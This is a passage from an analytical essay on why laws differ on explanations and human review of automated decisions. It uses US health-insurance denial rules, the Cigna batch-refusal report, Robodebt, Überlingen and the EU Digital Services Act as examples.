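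Appealing didn't help much while the judges accepted the rule. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, who attributes the failure of the safeguards in such cases to complicated rules and procedures and a lack of legal aid, among other things. An explanation of the risk score would have helped to expose the use of nationality, but a parent who knew why the model had picked her would still have owed €10,000 for a missing €500.

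### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they will pay for it. A patient who is told why a treatment was refused can respond, for example by sending more records, but waiting for an appeal may do permanent harm. An insurer that wrongly refuses also keeps the money. These are reasons to have a person check refusals but not approvals, and several laws now follow this approach.

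A California law in force since January 2025 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that. A Texas law passed in 2025 prohibits using an automated system to make such a refusal, "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

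Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans, also require a clinician with relevant expertise to review any refusal of coverage on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The insurer may use an algorithm to help, but must base the decision on each patient's circumstances.

State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional when someone appeals against a refusal made on medical grounds, but not before the initial refusal.

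It is also unclear how much a clinician has to do. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and procedures, and doctors refused the mismatched claims in batches. Cigna estimated in a company document that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

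Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and was used for low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. These points are relevant, because a doctor may have nothing to add if a test is never covered for a given diagnosis, and an error about money is easier to reverse than an error about surgery. But then the insurer should defend its use of an automatic rule, publish the criteria and make appeals easy, rather than attribute the decision to a doctor who hasn't opened the file. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue.

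None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. A minimum would be a crude measure, since a doctor could leave the file open without reading it. Regulators could learn more by planting errors and checking whether doctors catch them.

### The case for inherited law

A simpler explanation for many of these differences is that each sector applied the rules it already had. In the 1970s, when a scoring system was often a printed card, American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit. Since 1962 American drug makers have had to show that a drug works, but not how, so regulators of medical software were used to asking for trials. Judges were giving reasons for their decisions long before courts began using risk scores.

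Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about human involvement. They show that the law already requires, encourages, discourages or prohibits a human in the loop, often without anyone having planned it. For example, an American statute from 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images, but it gives companies that make other products a reason to keep a doctor in the loop, whether or not the doctor improves the decisions.

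Professions also protect their own roles. The California Medical Association sponsored that state's law on insurance refusals, which built on an older rule that only clinicians could make them. Radiologists help to write the guidelines on who must read a scan. No profession with comparable influence handles benefits claims, which may be why Robodebt's designers found it so easy to remove the compliance officers.

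Green finds that policymakers behind the 41 oversight policies appeal to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects either. Policies that take the same approach also share much of their wording. This looks more like copying than a fresh analysis of each decision.

Inherited law doesn't explain two of the cases well. After Überlingen, regulators reduced controllers' authority in well under two years, and the international associations of pilots and controllers both now complain that crews don't follow the machine's instructions often enough. In Australia, the inherited law was sound and required actual fortnightly earnings, but officials disregarded it to save money. So budgets are part of the explanation too.

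### What would tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are hard to separate because old laws may reflect the same features. For example, courts may have started giving reasons because punishment is an exercise of public power, so the custom may have a good purpose even though it is old.

Consumer credit is a useful comparison because the features of the decision are the same in America and Europe but the law differs. Both require reasons, as the features predict, but only Europe offers human involvement, which the features don't explain. In this small sample, the nature of the decision better accounts for who gets an explanation, while legal tradition better accounts for who gets human involvement.

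New kinds of decision offer another comparison, because little earlier law covers them. Social media companies remove enormous numbers of posts, users can act on the reasons they are given, and companies can restore posts. These features favour giving reasons for each removal and having a human review appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 fits this pattern. It requires platforms to provide a statement of reasons and bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. But the European lawyers who wrote the act could already draw on the GDPR, so a similar rule from a country without that tradition would be stronger evidence that the features explain the rule.

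Researchers could also study what happens when a feature changes but the law doesn't. Suppose better evidence on missed cancers becomes available to every country. If features drive the rules, screening programmes in different countries should start letting software clear scans at about the same time. If professional power matters more, the timing should depend on how many radiologists a country has, how it pays them and who sits on its guideline committee.
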